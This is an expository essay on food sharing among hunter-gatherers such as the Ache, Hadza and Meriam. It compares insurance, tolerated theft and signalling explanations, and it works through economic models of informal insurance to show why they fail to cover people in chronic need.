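A family can easily get through one bad day of hunting, but small children can probably survive only about a week without food. The Ache record eventually became long enough to count weeks without meat. It covers 14,364 hunting days by 148 men over 27 years, and in 4% of all seven-day runs a man got no meat. Hill and Hurtado inferred that a couple with young children would need food from others for about two weeks a year.

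That inference treats seven recorded hunting days as a calendar week. The record averages only 97 days per man, so some seven-day runs may combine days that were far apart. The runs also leave out what the man's wife gathered, although meat made up about 78% of the calories the Ache ate in the forest.

Whether 4% is more than bad luck would produce depends heavily on the daily success rate. If a man succeeds on 43.5% of days, which is within the range for the American tropics, and his days are independent, he should fail seven days in a row about 1.8% of the time (0.565^7), less than half the observed 4%. At the 60% success rate of the early treks, luck alone would produce such runs only 0.16% of the time. At 37%, it would produce them about 4% of the time, as observed.

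If 43.5% is right, quite ordinary but lasting differences in skill between hunters could account for the excess. If half the men succeeded on 31% of days and half on 56%, the average would still be 43.5%, but the poorer hunters would go without meat in 7.4% of their runs and the better ones in 0.3%, which averages 3.9%.

A hunter's failures may also cluster for temporary reasons, such as a month when game is scarce or a slow recovery from an illness. Peccaries and coatis became a smaller part of the Ache catch between the 1980s and the late 1990s, so a single average over 27 years mixes better times with worse ones. Anyone with the records could test whether the causes are temporary by checking if the same men had the meatless runs year after year.

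Pooling food evens out differences in luck but not in skill. If five men with the same long-run average divide their catch, each gives up meat on good days and gets it back on bad ones. If one of them is a consistently poor hunter, on average he receives a little more each week than he contributes, for as long as the pool lasts. His need is a mild form of chronic need, and what he receives is partly insurance and partly a subsidy. In their study of Ache generosity at Arroyo Bandera, Gurven and colleagues pointed out that consistently high producers gain least from daily pooling because they are the least likely to go without.

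Kaplan and Hill had already found lasting differences in productivity among the Ache and concluded that exchange between them was not completely balanced. They rejected the idea that good hunters gave away more than they received in order to avoid long stretches without meat. Nearly all of any extra meat goes to other families, so a hunter with that motive should stop once he has caught about as much as the others, but the better hunters hunted for longer. Kaplan and Hill suspected that these men were getting something other than food in return, such as more mates or healthier children.

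Plana, Pérez and Abeliuk (2023), in *Modularity of food-sharing networks minimises the risk for individual and group starvation*, later modelled the danger of long runs without food. In their simulation, people are linked in a network, and a few hunters sometimes catch prey large enough to feed several. Each person eats one unit and passes the rest to a randomly chosen neighbour, and anyone who goes without food for too many steps in a row dies. When food is scarce and uncertain, the networks that best combine individual survival with equal access to food can form tight clusters around hunters, which is another reason to expect small pools. The model gives every hunter the same chance of success, so it does not show what happens when some are reliably worse.

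### Hunting in a laboratory

In the field, luck is hard to separate from skill, and hungry neighbours can always put pressure on a hunter. Hillard Kaplan, who had recorded meals on the Ache treks, therefore turned to computer experiments with volunteers. In *Risk and the Evolution of Human Exchange*, Kaplan, Schniter and colleagues (2012) let each player forage in one of two patches in a virtual world. One patch gave high but very uneven returns, as hunting does, and the other gave low, steady ones. Players could freely transfer food to each other but could not enforce promises.

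*Risk & Sharing* (Kurzban 2012) describes a computer game played by students at Chapman University in California. Each player controlled a figure on the screen and moved food either into their own pot, which earned points and then cash, or to another player's figure. A pot held at most 18 units, so extra food from a big catch was worth less to the player who made it. Players whose figures stood close together could exchange typed messages, and the software did not allow theft.

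Players who foraged in the steady patch hardly shared. In the uneven patch, sharing grew sharply over the rounds, and players preferred to give to those who had given to them. Men and women shared different amounts, although the on-screen figures had no sex. Kaplan and colleagues took the results as strong support for the view that people readily set up exchanges to deal with uneven luck.

The experiment shows that insurance-like sharing can arise among people who cannot rob each other and have no authority to enforce agreements. It is less clear why the uneven patch produced more sharing. That patch also yielded more on average, so its players had more to spare as well as more need of protection. The students' quick success is also hard to attribute to an inherited disposition, because they came from a society full of contracts and insurance policies.

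Because the 2012 experiment ruled out theft, it could not compare theft with reciprocity. In *Experimental Tests of the Tolerated Theft and Risk-Reduction Theories of Resource Exchange*, Kaplan, Schniter and colleagues (2018) let players try to take food and let the owners resist at a cost to both sides. Many players began by taking. Over time they began giving voluntarily in return for earlier gifts, though the instructions had not suggested this. In the Hadza token game, players could not expect to benefit from the same partner's generosity again, and most took everything. Repeated dealings between the same people may therefore matter as much as uneven luck.

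### Lower variance does not identify the cause

The 2018 result fits Winterhalder's suggestion that sharing could begin as theft and turn into exchange. It also makes it harder to infer motives from a measured distribution of meat. The pooling formula assumes equal shares, and the simplest version of tolerated theft predicts them too. If hungry families keep taking meat until everyone has the same amount, then with n families a hunter loses a fraction 1 − 1/n of his catch. For the seven families of an Ache trek that is about 86%, close to the 89% of meat that actually left the family.

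A camp where people share food under pressure will have the same steady diet as a camp where they insure each other. Of the explanations that Gurven and colleagues compare, only reciprocal altruism requires that food given and food received roughly balance between the parties. To find out whether the Ache were insuring one another, researchers had to track both the meat people gave each other and the meat they got back.

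## 1987 to 2010: whether givers are repaid

In 1987 Nicholas Blurton Jones worked out how food could spread through a camp without anyone being repaid. In his theory of tolerated theft, each extra portion is worth less to the person who eats it. Suppose a hungry family values its first kilogram of meat at 10 units, the second at 6, the third at 3 and the fourth at 1. If a hunter comes home with four kilograms and his neighbour has none, the fourth kilogram is worth 1 to the hunter and 10 to the neighbour, so the neighbour will go to far more trouble to get it than the hunter will to keep it.

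If the effort and ill feeling of resisting amount to 5 units per kilogram, the hunter does better to give up the fourth kilogram and also the third, which is worth 3 to him and 6 to the neighbour. He would fight for the second, which is worth 6 to him and only 3 to a neighbour who already has two. Each family ends up with two kilograms. The hunter loses 4 units, the neighbour gains 16, and the neighbour owes nothing. If resisting took only 2 units per kilogram, the hunter would keep three kilograms, so the theory depends on meat being hard to defend.

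### Why hunt for other people?

Tolerated theft explains why a carcass is shared in camp, but it gives a man little reason to hunt, since he could stay at home and claim part of somebody else's kill. In 1991 Kristen Hawkes proposed the showing-off hypothesis. She treated large game as a public good, meaning that nobody can be excluded from it once it exists, and suggested that men hunt it for the attention it brings. A man who regularly feeds the whole camp may gain sexual partners, allies and deference. Hawkes had noticed that Ache men specialised in the foods that their own wives and children got the smallest share of.

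It is less obvious who would reward the hunter. If the people he fed are meant to return the favour, each of them would rather leave it to somebody else. Later versions avoid this problem by treating hunting as costly signalling, which means doing something that takes a lot of time, energy or risk and shows others one's ability or intentions. A man cannot easily fake the skill it takes to kill a kudu. A woman who chooses him as a mate does so in her own interest, not to repay him for meat.

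Gurven's review cites some evidence of such rewards. Successful hunters among the Meriam of Torres Strait had more sexual partners than poor hunters, and Ache women more often named good hunters as lovers outside marriage. But good hunters may also be healthier or cleverer, so these findings do not show that sharing meat won them their partners. Nobody had measured whether the benefits of esteem outweighed the loss of the food. Showing off for mates also does little to explain women's generosity. *Why Do Men Hunt?* (Gurven and Hill, 2009) reports that Ache and Hiwi women gave away about 55% of the food they collected, and often deliberately gathered more than their families could eat.

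### The Hadza test

Hawkes, James O'Connell and Blurton Jones tested the insurance explanation in *Hadza meat sharing* (2001). They had spent 256 days in Hadza camps between 1985 and 1988. Their later paper, *More Lessons from the Hadza about Men's Work* (2014), reports that men obtained 71 large animals in 2,072 hunter-days during that time. If a hunter gives meat now in exchange for meat later, he should be able to decide who gets the meat he gives, and men who supply more should receive more from other men's kills.

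Neither expectation held. News of a kill spread quickly by word of mouth, and circling vultures or hyena calls revealed its location. Men, women and children came to the carcass and claimed shares, often by asking "Where's mine?", which anthropologists call demand sharing. The amount of meat a man gave others was unrelated to the amount he received from them. The team suggested that a successful hunter might be trying to become a desirable neighbour.

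Gurven and Hill objected to both findings. They argued that comparing totals cannot show whether particular men repaid each other. They also pointed out that when the animal was very large, the hunter's family received 29.9 kilograms on average, while other families received 13.5. This difference is hard to reconcile with the simplest form of tolerated theft, which predicts equal shares. It is weaker evidence that hunters controlled the meat, since the rest of the camp may have thought the hunter deserved more.

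The objection about totals is weaker than it seems, because a man whose neighbours feed him equally well whether or not he hunts is not being repaid for hunting. The small number of kills is a more serious problem, because a Hadza man makes only about one big kill a month and a few lucky weeks could change his rank among providers.

### The Meriam test

The Meriam live on Mer, a volcanic island of three square kilometres between Australia and New Guinea. About 430 people in some 84 households fish, collect shellfish and hunt turtles there, and buy much of their other food. *Risk and reciprocity in Meriam food sharing* (2002) combines three sets of records. Bliege Bird, Bird and colleagues interviewed eight households at least twice a week for 15 weeks, followed foragers on 275 outings over several years, and recorded what happened to 121 of the 123 turtles brought in during one year.

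The researchers tested five predictions. If sharing works as insurance, people should share large harvests more often than small ones, and harvests from unreliable kinds of foraging more often than those from reliable kinds. Households that give more in total should receive more, pairs of households should repay each other, and people should favour the generous over those who only take. The prediction about size clearly held. Risk had a weak effect, which appeared mainly in comparisons between kinds of foraging in the same area. The predictions about repayment failed. Households that shared more often or more generously did not predictably receive more, and people did not discriminate against those who took shares and gave none.

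More than 80% of the sharing relationships between households were one-way, but this alone is weak evidence against repayment. The 121 turtles produced 1,199 gifts to households or feasts, roughly ten per turtle. If all 84 households had caught turtles equally often and given the shares to other households at random, about nine in ten of the sharing pairs would have been one-way within a single year. Better evidence is that there was no penalty for taking without giving.

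Mer is also a limited test of an insurance theory because households there had little need of protection. Food from the sea supplied an average of 630 calories per person per day, and people could buy the rest at a store, so a household that missed out on turtle did not go hungry. The study shows that people share widely without being repaid in kind, but it cannot show how the Meriam would have shared if a failed hunt had meant going hungry. A household that gives a turtle to a feast may also receive help or standing, which records of food would not include.

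### How much to keep and whom to feed

Gurven (2004), in *Reciprocal altruism and food sharing decisions among Hiwi and Ache hunter–gatherers*, replied with a model in which repayment can be partial and uncertain. A hunter comes home with an amount of food F, gives away A and keeps F − A. He divides A equally among n recipients, each of whom can be expected to return a proportion P. Because extra food is worth less and less, the value of an amount x is xᶜ, where c lies between 0 and 1. In its simplest form, sharing is then worth

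V = (F − A)ᶜ + n(PA/n)ᶜ,

against Fᶜ for keeping everything.

If F = 100 and c = ½, the value of food is the square root of the amount, so keeping everything is worth 10. If the hunter instead splits 75 equally among five people and each returns half, the 25 he keeps is worth 5 and the returns are worth 13.7, for a total of 18.7. He would break even if each of the five returned only a fifteenth of what they got, whereas a single recipient would have to return a third. Because several small meals on different days are worth more than one large one, a hunter can gain from sharing even when he gets back far less food than he gave.

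In the full model, returns are less valuable if they arrive on the same day, and recipients are either reliable or unreliable partners. Gurven also considered the effort that each extra recipient requires, such as walking to another house or keeping track of another debt. When that effort is included, the hunter does best by sharing with a limited number of families.

This calculation counts P as a benefit of giving. But if a hunter would receive the same food from others whether or not he shared, as the Hadza totals suggest, he would do better to keep his 100, which in the example would leave him with 23.7 instead of 18.7. The model therefore shows that weak repayment can be enough to make giving worthwhile, but not that repayment occurs.

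Gurven derived nine predictions from the model and tested them on the Hiwi and on the Ache of the Arroyo Bandera settlement. Most of the predictions also follow from tolerated theft or costly signalling, as this table of his results shows.

| Prediction | Also expected from tolerated theft? | Also expected from costly signalling? | Hiwi | Ache |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Families rarely give away a whole item | Yes | No | Mixed | Supported |
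| Only some of the available families get a share | No | No | Supported | Supported |
| Families give more to those who give more to them | No | No | Supported | Supported |
| People share large items more widely | Yes | Yes | Supported | Supported |
| The more families receive, the larger the fraction given | Yes | Yes | Supported | Supported |
| People share unpredictable foods more widely | Yes | Yes | Supported | Supported |
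| Giving and receiving match better in value than in weight | No | No | Mixed | Supported |
| Families that produce more give more | Yes | Yes | Mixed | Supported |
| Families with many dependants give less | Yes | No | Mixed | Mixed |

Only three predictions separate repayment from both rival explanations. The one about the number of recipients is fairly weak. On average, 2.6 of the 36 Hiwi families that could have received a share of an item did so, as did 1.9 of the 22 Ache families. Gurven thinks theft would have spread food further, because houses were on average only 32 metres apart among the Hiwi and 108 among the Ache. But the average Ache item of garden food weighed three kilograms, and neighbours may not have heard about it or thought it worth the walk. The prediction comparing value with weight held consistently only for the Ache, and testing it relied on taking the square root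 of each gift as a rough measure of its value. Most of the case for repayment therefore depends on whether families gave more to those who gave to them.

### How closely gifts match returns

Gurven measured contingency by comparing, for every pair of families, what the first gave the second with what the second gave the first. A coefficient of 0 means the two are unrelated, and 1 means they match perfectly. Relatives and neighbours may give to each other often for reasons other than repayment, so he also calculated the coefficients with kinship and the distance between houses held constant.

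With those controls, the coefficient for all Hiwi food was 0.29 by weight. It was 0.69 for meat and close to zero for roots, fruit and honey, as the insurance explanation predicts, since meat is the food foragers most often fail to bring home. Among the Ache, the coefficient was 0.48 for store-bought food, 0.21 for crops and 0.04 for forest food. The forest figure could easily be due to chance, though it rose to 0.23 when measured by value. Unlike the Hiwi, Ache families at the settlement thus repaid each other most closely for foods that do not depend on a hunter's luck, such as bread and cooking oil.

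The controls made little difference among the Hiwi, but the Ache coefficient for all food fell from 0.28 to 0.21 by weight, so living nearby and being related accounted for part of the association. Distance and kinship are also crude measures of a relationship. Two friends who eat together every evening will appear to repay each other closely, even if neither thinks of the food as a debt.

The fieldworkers among the Hiwi recorded every fifth item that people brought in, and mostly watched families who lived near them. Two closely watched families would therefore appear to give each other a lot. To deal with this, Gurven measured each gift as a percentage of the giver's recorded production, and the coefficient for Hiwi meat fell from 0.69 to 0.37.

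Repayment should also come after the gift, but most of these coefficients combine everything two families exchanged over the whole period. In *The Evolution of Contingent Cooperation*, Gurven (2006) split the 55 days of Ache observations into two halves and compared what one family gave another in the first half with what it got back in the second. By weight, the coefficient for all food dropped from 0.21 to 0.10, though it was still unlikely to be due to chance. Counting the number of gifts gave a higher coefficient, 0.26. Part of the drop comes from having fewer observations in each half, and some debts may have taken longer than a few weeks to repay. Still, the result suggests that much of the original match between giving and receiving reflected lasting friendships or habits of eating together.

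Gurven's review gives correlations for eight groups, most of them calculated without these controls. For all food, they range from 0.14 among the Meriam, which could be due to chance, to 0.65 among the Dolgan and Nganasan of Siberia. For meat, they range from about zero, for Meriam turtle and for Ache hunting trips, to 0.46 among the Hadza. Gurven interprets the typical figure to mean that a family giving another family 1% of its production can expect about a third of a per cent of that family's production in return.

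These short records would miss favours returned years later and any repayment in something other than food. Gurven and Hill therefore think that hunters may get back much more than the coefficients suggest. Hawkes's team answered that people would then have to keep track of several kinds of repayment at once, and that each would have a different view of who was in debt. The argument is also hard to test, because if any later kindness can count as repayment, no record of food could ever show that a hunter was not repaid. A test would also have to count weeding, childcare and other help, which none of these studies did.

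People may also receive food in return for working. Hiwi families who spent more hours foraging received more food from others, even after Gurven controlled for family size and food production. He found no such effect among the Ache, but he had figures only for men's foraging, and game supplied less than 10% of the calories at the settlement. Ache told Gurven and Hill that on forest trips, where meat was shared equally, a man had to hunt to get a share. The Ache warned teenage boys that they would not be fed if they did not go out, and generally excluded men who failed to help from the next trip.

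### The dispute over why men hunt

Whether meat is repaid matters so much to both camps because it bears on why men hunt. If it is never repaid, a hunter's family benefits only from the part it keeps, and men must hunt mainly for some reason other than feeding their families. Hawkes had argued in 1991 that Ache men could get more calories per hour from palm starch than from hunting. Gurven and Hill withdrew the earlier palm starch figure, which Hill had helped to publish, because the laboratory had misjudged how much of the palm was edible and because only one palm in 35 has usable starch. Their new estimates were 830 calories an hour from hunting and about 1,050 from palm products. An Ache man who took whatever he came across while hunting, including fruit and honey, averaged 1,340. Hadza men got about 1,500 an hour from big game and at most 1,170 from small game.

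Hawkes, O'Connell and Coxworth (2010), in *Family Provisioning Is Not the Only Reason Men Hunt*, replied that a man who wants to feed his family should care about how much food reaches them. An Ache family kept about 30% of its palm starch, or 300 calories per hour of work, but they estimated that it kept fewer than 100 calories per hour of hunting. Hadza men who tried hunting and trapping small animals for the researchers caught something on one day in three. Yet on 75 ordinary hunts, men usually ignored small animals and never spent more than about five minutes on them.

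Gurven and Hill, in *Moving beyond Stereotypes of Men's Foraging Goals*, responded that the food a hunter gives away is no more lost than an insurance premium deducted from pay. The comparison works only if hunters who stop giving also receive less, as people who stop paying premiums lose their cover. That was the point in dispute, because Hawkes's team had found that Hadza men who gave less meat did not receive less. Gurven and Hill had better evidence in another researcher's experiment, in which Hadza men did not rank displaying their hunting prestige above having their families eat well. They also cited a count from 1979 and 1980 of 145 small animals in 574 person-days, which suggests that Hadza men had not always ignored small game.

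Much of the exchange concerned the Hadza correlation of 0.46, which Gurven had calculated from the 2001 team's records. Hawkes and her co-authors showed that such a correlation can arise without repayment. If all hunters are equally successful and everyone in camp takes an equal share of every kill, two men who are in the observed camp on fractions a and b of days each eat from the other's kills at a rate proportional to a × b. Two men who are each there 80% of the time will be recorded eating from each other's kills 16 times as often as two men who are each there 20% of the time. Giving and receiving would match perfectly in the records.

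When they kept only pairs in which each man had been present for a kill by the other, 15 pairs remained, and the correlation depended on two of them. Both included the man with whom the team had camped longest. Gurven and Hill objected to discarding two pairs out of 15, particularly as these involved the most frequently observed hunters, whose figures should be the most accurate. They added that men may camp together because they want to share food, but the records cannot show whether they do, or whether they camp together for other reasons and so end up eating the same meat. Because of this and the small number of pairs, the Hadza are poor evidence for repayment between individuals. The finding about total amounts rests on the same few dozen kills.

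By 2010 both sides accepted that men hunt for more than one reason but disagreed about how much each reason mattered. Brian Wood and Frank Marlowe later found that Hadza men brought more food to their own families than to anyone else's. Hawkes's team accepted this in 2014 but argued that men could have fed their families better by also pursuing small game, and that the whole camp would then have had less meat. O'Connell, Hawkes and Blurton Jones (2025), in *Targeting the Hunting Hypothesis*, still hold that the Hadza evidence contradicts the view that men's hunting evolved to feed their wives and children.

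### What this means for people who cannot repay

If hunters cannot control who eats their meat, people who produce nothing can eat without promising anything in return. A hunter who seeks attention has no reason to object, because a disabled man can admire him as well as anyone else can. The disabled man's share is a by-product of the hunt, and the hunter loses little by it if most of the meat would have gone to others anyway.

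Tolerated theft helps the weak less than this suggests. In the example of the four kilograms, the neighbour got meat because the hunter would have lost 5 units by refusing him. A bedridden neighbour who could neither argue nor fetch a share would get nothing unless a relative did it for him. Old Siriono did sometimes steal food at night, and the others gossiped about them but did not punish them. But the Batak of the Philippines shared with fewer households in the lean season before the harvest, when more people must have been hungry. This suggests that owners could refuse, and that people who depended on others were most at risk when food was short.

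In Gurven's model, a hunter loses little by feeding someone who will never return anything. If he adds such a person to the five recipients in the earlier example, the value of sharing falls from 18.7 to 17.5. A small gain from another source, such as kinship or a reputation for generosity, could outweigh that loss. Gurven (2006) found that families who produced a lot tended to give more than they received, and families who produced little tended to receive more than they gave.

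The rule that people must work to eat could exclude disabled people or protect them, depending on whether others treat inability as an excuse. Gurven expected people to tolerate low production more readily when it was not the person's fault. Yet the Gunwinggu cut the shares of a group of families who produced too little until they produced more, while several Chácobo households in Bolivia lived off their neighbours for years because of what an ethnographer called poor planning or laziness.

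None of these records can show what happened to a person who could never work. Hawkes's team and Gurven both counted food by household, so a disabled adult appears in their data only as another person for the household to feed. A healthy brother could repay a gift to that household, and the figures would be the same whether the family gave the disabled adult a full share or almost nothing.

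## 1988 to 2024: models of insurance without enforcement, and why they fail for chronic need

A hunter may share meat in the hope of getting some back later, but nobody in a forager camp has the authority to enforce repayment. The same is true of many farming villages, and economists who studied those villages worked out when people would repay anyway. Their models mostly concern harvests, but they show precisely how much future help a giver must expect before today's gift is worth making, which the Ache and Hadza records left uncertain.

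### From Posner's argument to a repeated game

The legal scholar Richard Posner first made the argument, in words, in *A Theory of Primitive Society, with Special Reference to Law* (1980), which used economics to explain the institutions of societies without writing. Pascal Boyer summarises the insurance argument in *Institutions again* (Cognition and Culture). Insurance against a bad harvest is very valuable to farmers who cannot easily move away, and relatives who help each other in turn provide the best form of it. People then extend the language of kinship to larger groups, which widens the insurance pool. A gift serves as an insurance premium and also shows the neighbours what the giver has.

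This fits farmers better than foragers, who can walk to another camp. *Solidarity Networks in Preindustrial Societies* (Fafchamps 1992) recounts a dispute about peasants that Posner's argument offered a way to resolve. James Scott had described the peasants of Southeast Asia as believing that everyone had a right to subsistence, and Samuel Popkin replied with many cases of peasants cheating each other when they stood to gain. Posner argued that selfish people can go on supporting each other as long as the relationship lasts and cheating would lose them more later than it gains them now.

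Fafchamps uses a harvest to show why the relationship has to last. Several farmers agree in spring to pool their crops in autumn. If they will never deal with each other again, whoever has a good harvest does best to keep it, and since everyone can foresee this, no one can rely on the agreement. But if they will farm side by side for years, the others can refuse to help a cheat when his own crop fails. The farmers don't need to know how long they will be together, as long as there is always some chance of another year.

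Miles Kimball put the argument into mathematics in 1988, when he asked whether farmers in medieval England could have insured each other against crop failure with informal loans of food. In *Reciprocity without Commitment* (1993), Coate and Ravallion then worked out the best arrangement that two self-interested households can keep up without a contract. They assumed that the households are identical and that the size of a gift depends only on what the two have earned that season, regardless of who gave before.

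### The participation constraint

All these models rest on a participation constraint, which requires that every member always be better off staying in the arrangement than leaving it. The constraint is hardest to meet on a day when one person has plenty and the other has nothing. Let K be the utility (a number for how well off a person feels) that the person with plenty loses by giving that day. Let G be his average gain in utility on each later day if the sharing continues.

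A gain tomorrow is worth less to him now than the same gain today. The discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1, says how much less. Tomorrow's gain is worth δG now, the next day's δ²G, and so on without end. These terms add up to δG/(1 − δ), so he will give only if

K ≤ δG/(1 − δ).

The same condition can be written δ ≥ K/(K + G). If the camp punishes a man who refuses, for instance by shaming him, the punishment adds to the right-hand side of the first version.

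The discount factor, δ, depends on how likely the partners are to stay together as well as on how patient they are. If there is a 1% chance each day that they will part for good, δ cannot be above 0.99, however patient they are. Ache bands changed their membership several times a year, so a low δ for a particular pair of hunters would not mean that they were impatient.

### Two people with ten or two

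Suppose two people each bring in either 10 or 2 units of food a day, with equal probability and independently of each other, and always divide the total equally. Let utility be the natural logarithm of the amount a person eats, so each extra unit adds less utility than the one before.

On a quarter of days the first person has 10 units of food and the second has 2. They share equally, so each eats 6, and the first person's utility falls by ln(10/6) = 0.511. On another quarter of days the amounts are reversed, and his utility rises by ln(6/2) = 1.099. On the remaining days they have equal amounts and share nothing. Sharing therefore raises his utility by an average of (1.099 − 0.511)/4 = 0.147 a day. For him to give away 4 units on a lucky day, his discount factor δ must be at least 0.511/(0.511 + 0.147), or 0.78.

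Poverty can strengthen or weaken the reason to share. Fafchamps argues that the threat of exclusion is strongest where people would starve alone, and he quotes the anthropologist E. E. Evans-Pritchard: "It is scarcity not sufficiency that makes people generous." In the example, people have more reason to share if a bad day brings 1 unit instead of 2, because the discount factor needed falls from 0.78 to 0.68. But they have less reason if a good day brings only 4 units instead of 10, because the discount factor needed rises from 0.78 to 0.91. Poorer good days may be why the Batak shared with fewer households in the lean season.

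Now suppose that the partner becomes a worse forager and has a good day only with chance q, while the able person still succeeds half the time. The able person gains 1.099 when he fails and the partner succeeds, which happens on a fraction 0.5q of days. He loses 0.511 when he succeeds and the partner fails, on a fraction 0.5(1 − q) of days. His average daily gain is

0.805q − 0.255.

| Partner's chance of a good day (q) | Able person's average daily gain | Discount factor he needs |
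|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.147 | 0.78 |
| 0.40 | 0.066 | 0.88 |
| 0.35 | 0.026 | 0.95 |
| 0.32 | 0.002 | 0.996 |
| 0.25 | −0.054 | no value is enough |
| 0 | −0.255 | no value is enough |

If the partner's chance of success, q, is below about 0.32, equal sharing makes the able person worse off in the long run, however patient that person is. Insurance alone therefore gives a forager who succeeds on five days in ten no reason to share equally with one who succeeds on three, even though the less successful forager is not helpless.

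Smaller gifts can be sustained at lower values of q. At q = 0.25, the two could agree to give 1 unit instead of 4 when one has 10 and the other has 2. The able person then gains a little on average, and the arrangement holds if δ is at least 0.90. Unequal gifts can work at even lower values of q. At q = 0.1, the weak partner could give 4 units on the rare days when only he succeeds and receive 0.44 on the many days when only the able person does. Both gain on average, and both will keep to the agreement if δ is at least 0.89.

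That arrangement raises what the weak partner eats on those many days from 2 units to 2.44, while the able person still eats more than 9. So insurance can survive with a very poor forager, but only if the transfers are too small to feed him. At q = 0 the partner never has anything extra to hand over, so even the smallest gift is never repaid.

### Fair terms

Partners who differ in ability need not divide food equally. Bell, Gersbach and Haller (2024), in *Mutual Insurance in the Village and Beyond*, studied pairs who share on actuarially fair terms, meaning that each person gets on average what he or she brings in. In their simplest case, one partner has all the day's food and the other has none. If the first has it with probability p, that person eats a fraction p of it every day and the partner eats the rest, so both avoid days of hunger without either subsidising the other.

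They find that for two people, unequal average production is no great obstacle to complete insurance of this kind. If utility is the square root of the amount eaten, their condition implies that a person who has the food with chance p will stay in if δ is at least 1/(1 + √p). That is 0.59 for an equal partner and 0.76 for one who has the food one day in ten. The poor producer is the most tempted to leave, because on the day he has the food he must give up nine tenths of it in return for a tenth of the food on later days.

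Under actuarially fair insurance, a person who produces a tenth of the food receives a tenth of it, and a person who produces nothing receives nothing. Such insurance steadies each person's supply around what that person can produce, but a severely disabled adult needs food that others produce. Feeding that adult requires an actuarially unfair arrangement, in which the able members accept a permanent loss.

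### When gifts turn partly into debts

In Coate and Ravallion's model, past gifts have no effect on how households share food today. *Informal Insurance Arrangements with Limited Commitment* (Ligon, Thomas and Worrall, 2002) lets today's division of food depend on earlier ones, and shows that two households can then insure each other better.

When utility is logarithmic, full insurance would permanently fix each household's share of the joint income, but without enforcement the shares can change. The households keep their previous shares unless one of them would rather leave. If one has had a good day and would leave on those terms, they raise its share just enough to keep it in. The new shares then last until a household would again rather leave.

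In the example of the two foragers, suppose δ is 0.7, too low for equal sharing. If gifts don't affect later sharing, the lucky forager will give up at most 2.7 of his 10 units. Under the rule of Ligon and colleagues he gives up 3.2, because he keeps about 56% of whatever the two bring in on the following days. If both succeed the next day, he receives 1.3 units from the partner, and if both fail, he receives a quarter of a unit. This continues until the partner has a good day while he has a bad one. Then the shares reverse, and the debt ends whether or not the partner has repaid it.

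The payments look like instalments on a loan, though no one has fixed the sum. Ligon and colleagues cite ample evidence that people insure each other with such loans, typically without written records, collateral or legal means of enforcing repayment, and on the understanding that the borrower may pay late or not at all if things go badly. With three income levels, their rule can even require the worse-off household to pay the better-off one, because its earlier debt outweighs the help it would receive.

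All this matters only within a narrow range of the discount factor, δ. In one of their examples, each household has a one-in-ten chance of losing half its income in any period. Complete insurance can last if δ is above 0.965, households share partially and run up debts if it is between 0.855 and 0.965, and nobody shares anything if it is below 0.855.

Adding debts to the model helps an unlucky person more than a disabled one. The lucky forager gives an extra half unit because he expects a share of his partner's later catches. A partner whose injury will never heal will have no later catches, so a self-interested giver would give him nothing, just as in the model without debts.

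### Three Indian villages

Ligon and colleagues tested their model on 106 farming households in Aurepalle, Shirapur and Kanzara, three villages in southern India, using six years of records of each household's income and its spending on food and clothing. The economist Robert Townsend had already shown that people in these villages pooled much of their risk. But when a household's income fell, its consumption fell a little too, which would not happen if the village pooled all of its risk.

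The three economists compared four possibilities: no sharing, full pooling, gifts without memory, and gifts that turn into debts. Households' consumption was nowhere near what it would have been with no sharing. The model with debts matched actual consumption best in all three villages, though not by much. In Kanzara, the correlation between predicted and actual consumption was 0.76 with debts, 0.75 with gifts without memory, and 0.69 with full pooling. In Aurepalle the figures were 0.73, 0.73 and 0.60, in the same order.

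The model's main success was with Townsend's puzzle. When a household's share of village income changed, its share of consumption changed by 28% as much in Aurepalle, 12% in Shirapur and 13% in Kanzara. The model, fitted to changes in consumption, gave about 13% in every village, which is very close to the observed figures for Shirapur and Kanzara but less than half the figure for Aurepalle. In a further test that allowed for lasting differences between households, however, its remaining errors were unrelated to income in all three villages.

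The same version failed to explain how well off households were on average. It greatly overstated inequality, and well-off households consumed less than it predicted. When Ligon and colleagues fitted the model to levels of consumption instead, predicted inequality was closer to actual inequality, but predicted consumption hardly responded to income. They could not match both inequality and the response to income with one set of parameter values.

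The extra equality could reflect generosity towards poor households, beyond what insurance would pay for, but the three economists mention other possible explanations. Rich households may care about risk differently, large households may live more cheaply per person, and the model leaves out saving. Leaving out saving is a serious problem because recorded income in Aurepalle was 1.6 to 2.9 times recorded consumption, and the economists scaled income down to make the two equal.

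The test also provides little evidence about chronic need, because the estimates assume that each household's income in one year was independent of its income the year before. In the model, some households could be permanently poorer than others, but none could fall into lasting illness, the change most likely to make a neighbour reconsider helping.

### Waiting for a partner to recover

An illness that might end can be put into the participation constraint directly. Suppose that feeding a sick partner costs the giver c a day and that once the partner recovers, sharing is worth b a day to the giver. Let r be the chance of recovery on any given day. If the partner is well again tomorrow, the relationship is worth b/(1 − δ) from then on. Let V be the value of going on feeding him while he is sick. Then

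V = −c + δ[rb/(1 − δ) + (1 − r)V].

The giver pays c today, and tomorrow he has either a healthy partner or the same decision to make again. Walking away is worth 0, so he should go on only if V is at least 0. Solving for V gives the condition

δrb/(1 − δ) ≥ c.

The calculation does not include what the giver has already provided. If feeding the partner was worthwhile on the first day of the illness, it is just as worthwhile on the fiftieth, as long as the chance of recovery is the same.

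If δ = 0.99 and the daily gain is a tenth of the daily cost, the left-hand side is 9.9rc, so r must be at least 0.101. An illness with that chance of ending each day lasts about ten days on average. The giver will therefore feed a partner he expects to be ill for less than about ten days, and abandon one he expects to be ill for longer.

The ten-day limit depends heavily on the numbers chosen. The limit in days is b/c multiplied by δ/(1 − δ), and δ/(1 − δ) is 99 here. If the giver gains as much from a day of healthy partnership as they lose from a day of feeding, they will feed a sick partner for up to 99 days. For the two foragers who get 10 or 2 units, with a sick partner who gets 2 every day, the limit is about 55 days. It is higher for a hunter who has just killed a large animal, because that hunter loses very little by feeding one more person.

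The giver's patience matters just as much. Bell and colleagues doubt that even villagers in poor countries discount the future by more than 2.5% a year. At that rate, with the gain still a tenth of the cost, the giver would wait about four years. Ligon and colleagues estimated yearly discount factors between 0.70 and 0.95 in India, which imply a wait between three months and two years. Self-interest can thus explain long care for someone expected to recover, at least where the two will still be neighbours afterwards.

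The model cannot explain any care for someone in chronic need. When r is 0, the left-hand side is 0 whatever the values of δ and b, so the condition holds only if the giver loses nothing by feeding the person. Greater patience can raise the left-hand side without bound when need is transient, but not when it is chronic.

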